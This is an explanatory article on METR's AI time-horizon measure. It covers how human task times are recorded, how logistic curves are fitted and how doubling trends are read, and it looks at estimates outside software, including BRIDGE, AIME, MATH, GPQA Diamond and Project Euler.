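# AI time horizons outside software engineering

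## What a time horizon measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a suitably skilled person. A system with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours, with better odds on shorter tasks and worse odds on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and first applied it to software work.

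A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a score of 60% on one has no obvious meaning outside it. Benchmarks also saturate, often within a year or two, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. No single benchmark could therefore compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. To address these problems, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as a common scale, an idea it credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

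### Timing people

The method starts with tasks of very different lengths, and Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems, each counted as taking eight hours. These tasks and METR's later additions form the METR software suite, and a program scores nearly all the work on them.

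METR then pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and each timed attempt is a human baseline. The original study used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work by people with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and they don't know the code beforehand. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which it calculates by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back into minutes. This reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. METR had no baseline for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

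Some of these conventions change the result. Only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its timings. One of the paper's main authors defended the choice in a January 2026 METR note, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a person who gives up after six hours has also shown that the task can take more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

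The choice of people to time matters much more. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and timed two groups of humans on them. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon on METR's scale may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who already knows the project. METR advises readers to think of the human in the comparison as a new hire or a freelancer.

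### Fitting the curve

The models attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. In the original study, each model got about eight tries at every task. METR counts each try as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and they fall roughly in step with the logarithm of task length. Going from five minutes to ten costs a model about as much as going from five hours to ten. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to each model's results:

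P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The value of t comes from the human baselines, and METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon.

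The slope, β, describes how quickly the success rate changes on either side of that point. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure (the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding) by e^β, which is about 1.8 when β = 0.6. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon has the following curve.

| Task length | Predicted success | Odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 0.30 |
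| 1 hour | 65% | 0.55 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 hours | 35% | 1.8 |
| 8 hours | 23% | 3.3 |
| 16 hours | 14% | 6.0 |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer. This model still completes almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it fails a third of one-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success on tasks about 24 minutes long, which is about 2.3 doublings below its horizon. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that their models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

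However, the 80% figure is not independent evidence. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on hard tasks affect its shape on easy ones, and a model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Its January note estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair.

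Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems on average, but difficulty varies widely among tasks of similar length. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

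Even the average relation is less regular than the formula assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve in place of the straight line in log t. In this fit, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises nearly linearly with log t elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

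### Two common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, expressed as the time a person would need to do them. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the system can work unattended for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent could also be slower than a person, but spending a whole night on a task that takes a person 20 minutes would not lengthen its horizon.

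It is also a mistake to add up short tasks and count them as one long task. By METR's definition, a model that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could split those problems and finish in an hour, and METR counts work as a single task only if people can't trivially divide it like this. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Length in this sense stands for how much a person must keep in mind and build on, which a large amount of work does not by itself require.

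### The software trend

On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for frontier models, meaning those with a longer horizon than every earlier model. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that horizons grew exponentially. The doubling time was 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

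METR is more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a selection of tasks that happens to be too hard lowers all their horizons together and barely changes the growth rate. Error bars on single horizons have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR's view. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the calculation, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

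Both versions of METR's task suite show time horizons growing faster in recent years, but part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR released the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 with 228 tasks. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is 196 days on both versions, but the revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. It cut the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the measured growth between them faster.

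By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of that length, including many that the model mostly fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The point where a strong model's curve crossed 50% therefore depended on a few tasks with guessed lengths. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

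The shortage also makes the recent growth rate less certain. If METR's staff consistently overestimate how long the longest tasks take people, the newest models' measured horizons will be too long and the acceleration will look greater than it is. Consistent underestimates would have the opposite effect.

METR responded with harder tasks and published an updated measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also notes that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on coverage by the news site The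 Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

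Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in horizon. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after o3, they would not have reached a 40-hour week until towards the end of 2027. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of it exceeding about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had closed half the gap to 24 hours.

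All these figures describe software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where tasks are easy to specify and a program can check the answer. The starting level and growth rate may differ in mathematics, driving, office work or handling physical objects, so each field needs its own measurements. METR first looked beyond its software suite in July 2025 and found similar exponential growth in most of the domains it examined, but very different absolute horizons. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight were, by METR's account, 40 to 100 times shorter.

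## Estimating horizons from benchmarks that never timed people

Timing people is the most laborious part of measuring a time horizon, and few benchmark makers do it. A typical benchmark in mathematics or computer use comes with model scores and, at best, a rough guide to how long the tasks take people. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025), published by METR in July 2025, describes a way to estimate horizons from this limited data. These estimates need more assumptions than METR's software horizons, and some of those assumptions can change a result several-fold.

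### From a score to a horizon

Kwa and Cheng begin with a benchmark that gives some indication of how long its tasks take people, such as annotators' estimates or a contest's time limit. This information has to give a plausible spread of task lengths, but it need not give an exact length for every task. They then collect published scores for as many models as they can.

Some benchmarks publish separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. If these groups differ in length, the scores show how fast a model's success falls as tasks get longer, and METR can estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. It does this by maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of h and β, the logistic formula predicts a success rate p for each group. METR picks the pair that makes the model's actual results most probable, which is the pair with the highest value of

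Σ n (s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p))

Here n is the number of tasks in a group, s is the model's actual success rate on them, and the sum runs over all groups. METR fits its software results similarly, but uses single tasks instead of groups.

More often, only an overall score is public. One number can't determine two unknowns, because a longer horizon with a shallow slope can produce the same score as a shorter horizon with a steep one. METR therefore assumes that β = 0.6, which is near the middle of the range its original software results imply. It then searches for the h that satisfies

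overall score = average over all tasks of σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The right-hand side rises steadily as h increases, so only one value of h fits, and a computer finds it quickly by trial and error.

METR then fits a trend line through the frontier models' horizons, as it does for software. Each benchmark has its own frontier models, because METR compares a model only with earlier ones on the same benchmark.

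### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes, and only overall scores are public. The table gives the horizon for each combination of two overall scores and two assumed slopes, along with the implied success rate for each group of tasks.

| Overall score | Assumed β | Horizon | 2-minute tasks | 8-minute tasks | 32-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
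| 60% | 0.6 | 14 minutes | 85% | 62% | 33% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 12 minutes | 96% | 68% | 16% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 380 minutes | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 95% | 1.2 | 94 minutes | over 99% | 99% | 87% |

An assumed slope matters most when scores are near saturation. At a score of 60%, the horizon falls within the range of the benchmark's task lengths, and doubling the slope hardly changes it. At 95%, doubling it cuts the horizon to a quarter. The benchmark has no tasks close to six hours long, so the estimate comes from extending the curve past the data, and a shallow curve drops to 50% at a much longer task length than a steep one.

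Separate scores for the three groups would easily determine the slope for the 60% model, which would get either 33% or 16% of the longest tasks right, depending on the slope. They would help much less for the 95% model, which would get either 89% or 87% right, because 100 tasks of each length would be too few to distinguish those scores reliably.

Small errors in the score also change the horizon more when the score is close to 100%. With β = 0.6, a score of 90% on this benchmark gives a horizon of about 150 minutes, 95% gives 380, and 97% gives 710. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, a model that scores 95% has solved about 97% of the tasks with a correct key, so its horizon should be about 700 minutes instead of 380.

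The horizon is just as sensitive to the assumed slope when scores are very low. A score of 5% gives a horizon of 10 seconds if β = 0.6 and 41 seconds if β = 1.2. The slope also affects the measured growth rate. If the best score rose from 5% to 95% over three years, the shallow slope (β = 0.6) would give 11 doublings and a doubling time of 3.2 months, while the steep slope (β = 1.2) would give seven doublings and a doubling time of 5.1 months. METR's doubling times for software change little when the analysis changes, partly because METR has enough data to fit the curves. On a benchmark with only overall scores, assuming too shallow a slope makes progress look faster than it is.

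### Guessing and human failure

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that picks at random scores 25%. Without a correction, the formula would give that program a horizon of 1.7 minutes on the invented benchmark. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind METR's curve, has a standard remedy, which is to add a guessing rate γ:

P(success) = γ + (1 − γ) σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

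With γ = 0.25, the success rate can't fall below 25% however long the task is, and only the part of the score above that level counts as evidence of ability. If the invented benchmark were multiple choice, a 60% score would mean solving 47% of the tasks without guessing, and the horizon would drop from 14 minutes to less than seven. Kwa and colleagues left this correction out of their software study because only some of their shortest tasks were multiple choice, and it affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The correction matters far more for a science exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions.

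METR's cross-domain method also accounts for human failure. If experts spend 30 minutes on each question and get 60% of them right, 30 minutes understates the work behind a correct answer. A simple adjustment is to divide the time per attempt by the success rate, which gives 50 minutes per correct answer. This assumes that failures are due to chance and that another attempt could succeed, so it will be too generous where the experts cannot answer some questions at all.

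The treatment of failures can greatly change an estimated time horizon. Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to the people they had timed, as if they were another AI system. This gave a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, which is shorter than o3's and well below the roughly eight hours one might expect, since people were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to come from how they had set up the payments.

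### Where task length predicts little

A time horizon is informative only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. Kwa and Cheng exclude data for which the fitted β is below 0.25. At that value, a model with a 50% chance on a one-hour task still has a 30% chance on a ten-hour task, and has at least an 80% chance only on tasks shorter than about 80 seconds. On such a flat curve, the 50% point barely separates tasks the model can do from tasks it can't, and a small change in the scores shifts it a lot.

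The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the 50% horizon and the slope:

horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(ln 2 / β)

With β = 0.25, the 80% horizon is 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with about five times for METR's software results.

The relation between human time and model success was so weak on video questions that METR doubted whether a time horizon was a sound measure for them, as Fithian notes.

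The cut-off tests only the first of two properties that Fithian says a human time scale needs, and only on average. The first is that human time predicts which tasks are hard for AI systems. The second is that multiplying human time by a given factor increases difficulty by about the same amount everywhere on the scale. METR's software tasks pass the cut-off comfortably, yet their difficulty for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time. A benchmark whose tasks all lie in that range could have a very shallow slope even if time predicts difficulty well over a wider range.

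### Checks on METR's own tasks

METR has every model's result on every task in its software suite, so it can test the effect of discarding some of that detail. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compared about a dozen ways to draw the curves. For each family of similar tasks, METR fitted a model's curve without that family, then predicted the model's performance on the omitted tasks. One slope shared by all models gave the best predictions, ahead of a separate slope for each. Fithian repeated the comparison with a different way of splitting the tasks, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

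This supports METR's decision to fix β when it has only overall scores. Estimating a slope for each model seems to add more noise than information, even with 228 tasks. But the evidence covers only software. A shared slope could work just as well in mathematics and have a value of 1.2.

The choice also noticeably affects the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours with its own slope and a little over eight with the shared slope. The separate fit is fragile because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Benchmarks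 with separate scores for easy and hard tasks are open to the same distortion, so more detailed scores don't always give a more reliable horizon.

METR also tested how well people guess task lengths, using some software tasks for which a researcher had written down an estimate before anyone was timed. It found that 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. An informed guess is therefore not much worse than timing one person once. But the people guessing design timed tasks for a living and were estimating work in their own field. An outsider's guess about an olympiad problem or a legal memo could be much further off.

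A uniform error in the task times shifts every horizon but does not change the doubling time. Random errors weaken the relation between task length and success, which makes the curve look shallower. To estimate this effect, METR added extra noise to its task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. This correction reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% under most of the curves it tried, with a wide margin of error. The 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

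Errors that vary with task length distort a trend the most. Suppose annotators guess a quarter of the true time for easy tasks but get the hard ones right. Early models, which can do only easy tasks, will have horizons four times too short, while later models' horizons will be correct, so the measured trend will include two extra doublings.

Estimated task times may have distorted the trend when Kwa and colleagues first tried their method on an outside benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Annotators had sorted them into four bands, from less than 15 minutes to more than four hours, based on how long each would take an engineer who already knew the code a little. Horizons on the benchmark grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. Kwa and colleagues suggest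 that the annotators' assumption led to underestimates, especially for the easier tasks, because a newcomer needs time to learn the code even when the fix is trivial. Both sets of tasks cover the same kind of work, so a twofold difference in doubling times between separate domains could also come from how people estimated the task times.

### Inferring difficulty from the models' results

Another approach uses no human times for the new benchmark. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which AI systems succeed at it, then converts that difficulty into human time using METR's timed tasks.

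Item response theory comes from educational testing. If students sit different exams, their percentage scores aren't comparable, because one exam may have been easier. The theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A question that only strong students get right must be hard, and a student who gets hard questions right must be strong. The version that Liu and colleagues use has this formula:

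P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the AI system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding. METR's formula has the same form, but METR sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time instead of estimating it from results. METR also fits the steepness of the curve for each AI system, while Liu and colleagues fit it for each task.

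*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data with a model in which a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time plus a random amount for each task. The estimated doubling time was 4.3 months, close to METR's, but the 80% horizons differed. Moss found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time if the task took a person 21 minutes. For a task picked at random from all those of a given length, the figure was less than a minute, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes.

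A statistician who works with METR replied that their own similar analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. They thought the most likely reason was that Moss had treated guessed task times like measured ones, so errors in the guesses looked like real differences in difficulty. If so, how an analysis treats guessed times can change an 80% horizon more than tenfold, even on tasks that METR designed for the purpose.

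### How BRIDGE converts difficulty into time

Liu and colleagues collected successes and failures for more than 100 models and agent systems on five benchmarks: METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (past machine-learning competitions), Cybench (security challenges) and GDPval (work from 44 occupations). Their data covered 51% of the possible combinations of system and task.

They estimated all the difficulties and abilities in a single fit. The resulting scale has no units, because adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions unchanged. To attach minutes to it, they compared the difficulty of METR's tasks with the human times METR had measured:

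log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The points lay close to a straight line, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. Liu and colleagues could then use the line to estimate the human time for any other task in the fit, without anyone having attempted it.

They checked these predictions on two benchmarks that have some human data. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions generally rose from one band of annotated times to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the human time, which is how long the first team to solve the challenge in competition took.

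The Cybench result is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues dropped every task that no AI system had solved, because the results couldn't show how hard those tasks were. The dropped tasks are the hardest ones, and the most important for forecasting future models. On the remaining tasks, R² was only 0.45. Together, that R² and the share of estimates within a factor of two suggest that the remaining tasks did not vary much in length. If so, predicting the same mid-range time for every task would also have put many estimates within a factor of two.

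To measure the trend, Liu and colleagues took the most able system in each two-month period and converted its ability into minutes. Horizons doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours by late 2025, close to METR's figure for GPT-5, a model released that August. The estimates are also stable. When Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of their results at random, the new ranking of tasks by difficulty had a correlation of 0.94 with the original.

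But this does not independently confirm METR's trend, because the minutes come from METR's timed tasks, and the results for the oldest models, from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, come only from METR's tests. In Fithian's analysis of those tasks, ability scores from an item response fit, stretched and shifted to match METR's scale, reproduced METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. An ability scale calibrated with METR's tasks should therefore show a growth rate close to METR's. The research group Epoch AI builds a related ability scale from whole benchmarks but does not convert it into human time.

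### Asking language models for task times

A cheaper option is to ask a language model how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They gave each model the full task description, background such as the name of the software project, and examples of tasks of different lengths, then asked it for one estimate in minutes with a justification.

Both models did worse than BRIDGE. On Cybench, they ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates covered too narrow a range, so long tasks got much the same estimates as shorter ones.

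The narrow range is the more serious fault for a time horizon because it distorts the doubling time. Suppose the actual task times range from two minutes to eight hours, but a model's guesses range only from ten minutes to an hour. If the horizons of successive AI systems advanced from the shortest task to the longest, they would have doubled almost eight times, but the guesses would show fewer than three doublings.

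Newer models give consistent estimates of how long work takes people. *AgentTime* (2026) found that asking Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol about "a human expert" instead of "a skilled human professional" changed their estimates by only about 3%. In one case, Fable estimated 240,000 minutes and Sol 250,000, both roughly two years of full-time work. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both models could easily be wrong in the same way about how fast people work. Checking the estimates would require timing people on at least a sample of the tasks.

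### Does a conversion learned on software assume the answer?

BRIDGE gives each AI system one ability score for all benchmarks and converts that score into time with one formula. A system's estimated 50% horizon is therefore the same in every domain, whatever its benchmark results.

Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon in software, but in another domain, such as web browsing, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person one minute. Its real horizon there is one minute. BRIDGE would use only the model's success rate, so it would rate these tasks as hard as one-hour software tasks and assign them a human time of one hour. The predicted task times would be sixty times too long, and the estimated horizon would still be one hour.

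The growth rate is taken from software in the same way. In METR's tasks, one unit of difficulty corresponds to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. If it corresponded to a 1.5-fold increase in another domain, the same gain in ability would lengthen horizons half as fast there, so a doubling time of six months in software would become 12 months. Researchers couldn't detect this difference without human times from the other domain.

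BRIDGE's 80% horizons vary by benchmark, from about 20 minutes on GDPval to 1.1 hours on MLE-bench. This variation is a poor substitute for separate measurements because it reflects how gradually success falls as difficulty rises on each benchmark, and the minutes still come from the conversion learned on METR's tasks.

The benchmarks also have few models in common. Six models had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, but none had results on both METR's tasks and GDPval, so the comparison between software and office work depends on linking models through other benchmarks they share. This is valid only if the same underlying ability determines how well a model fixes code and how well it writes a report for a client.

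BRIDGE most often predicts that GDPval tasks take humans 4 to 15 minutes, but OpenAI, which created the benchmark, put the average at about seven hours of expert work. Part of the gap may come from lenient grading, since Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade the work without an expert's version for comparison and counted "close to meeting the requirements" as a success. The rest would mean that models can handle much longer tasks in this kind of office work than in software. The predicted times alone would not have revealed the discrepancy, which is visible only because OpenAI had collected real ones.

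METR's July 2025 method can detect differences between the horizons of different domains because it estimates human time separately for each benchmark. It takes only the slope from software, which has little effect on the results for models with middling scores. Its weakness is that the time estimates could well be wrong by a factor of four, so a twofold difference between two domains means little. Such errors could explain the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use only if they were far larger than the errors in METR's own guesses usually were.

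BRIDGE would be more useful with some timed tasks from each new domain. If the predicted times matched the measured ones, as they roughly do on Cybench, that would be evidence that horizons in that domain are similar to those in software. If the predicted times were all too long by the same factor, that factor would show how much shorter the horizon is. A plot of difficulty against human time would also show whether the relation between them holds at all. Fithian suggests that it may not hold in robotics, and that some other property of a task might predict its difficulty for a machine better than human time does.

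## Mathematics contests and science exam questions

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used the time limit of AIME, a mathematics contest, to estimate how long its questions take people. For MATH, a collection of contest problems, the times came from a researcher who timed himself, and for GPQA Diamond, a science test, they came from experts. In spring 2025 the best models' horizons on these tests ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200, similar to those for software, and were doubling every two to six months. On practice versions of AIME, which METR calls Mock AIME, they were doubling about every three months.

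### Timing the AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students 180 minutes for 15 questions, which get harder through the paper. Thomas Kwa, who had sat the exam four times at school, estimated how a contestant should divide the time. He assumed that question times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest. Question k then takes

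tₖ = a × 5^((k − 1)/14)

The 15 times must add up to 180 minutes, so the first question gets about 4.8 minutes and the last gets about 23.8.

METR then corrected for human failure by dividing each time by the chance that a contestant solves the question. Its reference contestant scores about 10 out of 15, roughly in the top 250 in the US. This contestant has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. The table's values for the questions in between rest on the assumption that the log-odds fall evenly, which gives a total score of 9.3.

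| Question | Exam time | Chance of solving it | Adjusted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 minutes | 98% | 4.9 minutes |
| 5 | 7.5 minutes | 90% | 8.4 minutes |
| 8 | 11 minutes | 70% | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 17 minutes | 29% | 58 minutes |
| 15 | 24 minutes | 10% | 4 hours |

Most of the long end of the scale comes from the correction, which widens the gap in length between the easiest and hardest questions from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. At one doubling every three months, the extra 3.3 doublings amount to about ten months of measured progress.

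A stronger reference contestant would lower both the horizons and their growth rate. If the contestant had an even chance of solving question 15, its length would be 48 minutes instead of four hours, and the whole exam would span only 3.3 doublings. Models that progressed from the first question to the last over the same period would have a doubling time of about five months instead of three. METR acknowledges that task lengths would be shorter for top scorers, and chose a weaker contestant to match the people who set its other baselines.

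The adjusted length is also an odd measure of task length. It is the average total time that people of this standard would spend if they tried a question one after another until somebody solved it. For question 15, ten people would spend 24 minutes each, or four hours in total. No single person works for four hours, and the ten could all work at once, so a four-hour AIME question has little in common with four hours of debugging.

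### One researcher and 28 problems

MATH sorts its contest problems into five levels of difficulty. Kwa wrote a small app to time himself and worked through problems without a calculator until he had four examples at each level. He got 24 of 28 right. METR fitted a distribution of times to each level and divided the times by his success rate at that level.

Each level had five or six attempts on average, so one more mistake would increase its estimated task length by at least a fifth. A bigger uncertainty is that all the times come from one person, Kwa, who had qualified three times for the national olympiads above AIME. Progress would look faster if the times came from someone who was slower mainly on the hard problems. METR also had no results on individual MATH problems, so it couldn't check whether the models' success rates fell as steeply as it assumed when Kwa's times increased.

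### How the link with human time fades on GPQA

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would be little help. METR defined the length of each question as the average of two experts' times. It also had Epoch AI's results for models on every question, so it could see how steeply each model's success fell as expert time rose.

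GPT-4 Turbo, which had a low score, appeared to succeed clearly less often on questions that took experts longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a high score, this relation was weak. The best models did not do much worse on long questions than on short ones, and METR concluded that it could not measure their horizons reliably. On Mock AIME, the slope of success against human solving time was about the same for weak and strong models.

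A likely reason is that a strong model's few failures have little to do with question length. Suppose 5% of the questions, long and short alike, have a wrong answer in the key. A model that knew all the science would score 95% at every length. Its fitted slope would be zero, and its curve would never reach 50%. METR suggested such errors as one possible explanation for the long horizon and shallow slope of OpenAI's o3-mini, but did not test it. Assuming the usual slope of 0.6 for every model hides the problem. When METR assumed that slope and used overall GPQA scores, horizons appeared to grow faster than when it used results for each question.

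By late 2026, the leading models made few errors on GPQA Diamond from which to fit a time horizon. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in the second half of that year, scored 96.0%, or about eight wrong answers. The five other models in the comparison scored between 92.6% and 95.3%, so about seven questions separate the best of the six from the worst.

### A newer horizon from Project Euler

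The most direct mathematics time horizon since METR's uses recorded human times from Project Euler, a website that publishes problems with a single numerical answer. People usually find the answer by combining a mathematical idea with a computer program. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) compares these times with 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

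Each problem's length is the geometric mean of its five fastest times, because slower users may simply have started later. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 4.3 hours, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.4 hours, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a horizon of 2.6 hours. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon was about five minutes. A line through the seven models that set records in between gives a doubling time of about 75 days.

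This doubling time roughly agrees with the three months for Mock AIME, although the problems, the period and the source of human times all differ. It is also close to the 89 days METR found for software since 2024. The absolute horizons are much less certain because they depend heavily on how many of the fastest people are counted.

| People counted | Average task length | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
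|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 20 | 63 minutes | 18 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3.3 hours | 107 hours | 38 hours | 45 hours |

Counting 50 people instead of one makes the average task about 12 times longer but GPT-5.4's horizon 40 times longer. It also moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from behind Opus 4.6 to ahead of it. The choice of people therefore doesn't scale all the horizons equally, and it could change the doubling time too. The fastest solvers may also have used AI, which would make the problems look shorter than they are for an unaided person.

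Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Its mathematics horizon, measured on Project Euler problems, is shorter than that if human times are based on the 20 fastest solvers and longer if they are based on the 50 fastest. METR times ordinary professionals, while the first people to solve a Project Euler problem are probably exceptional, so the two horizons can't be compared to tell whether the model is better at software or mathematics.

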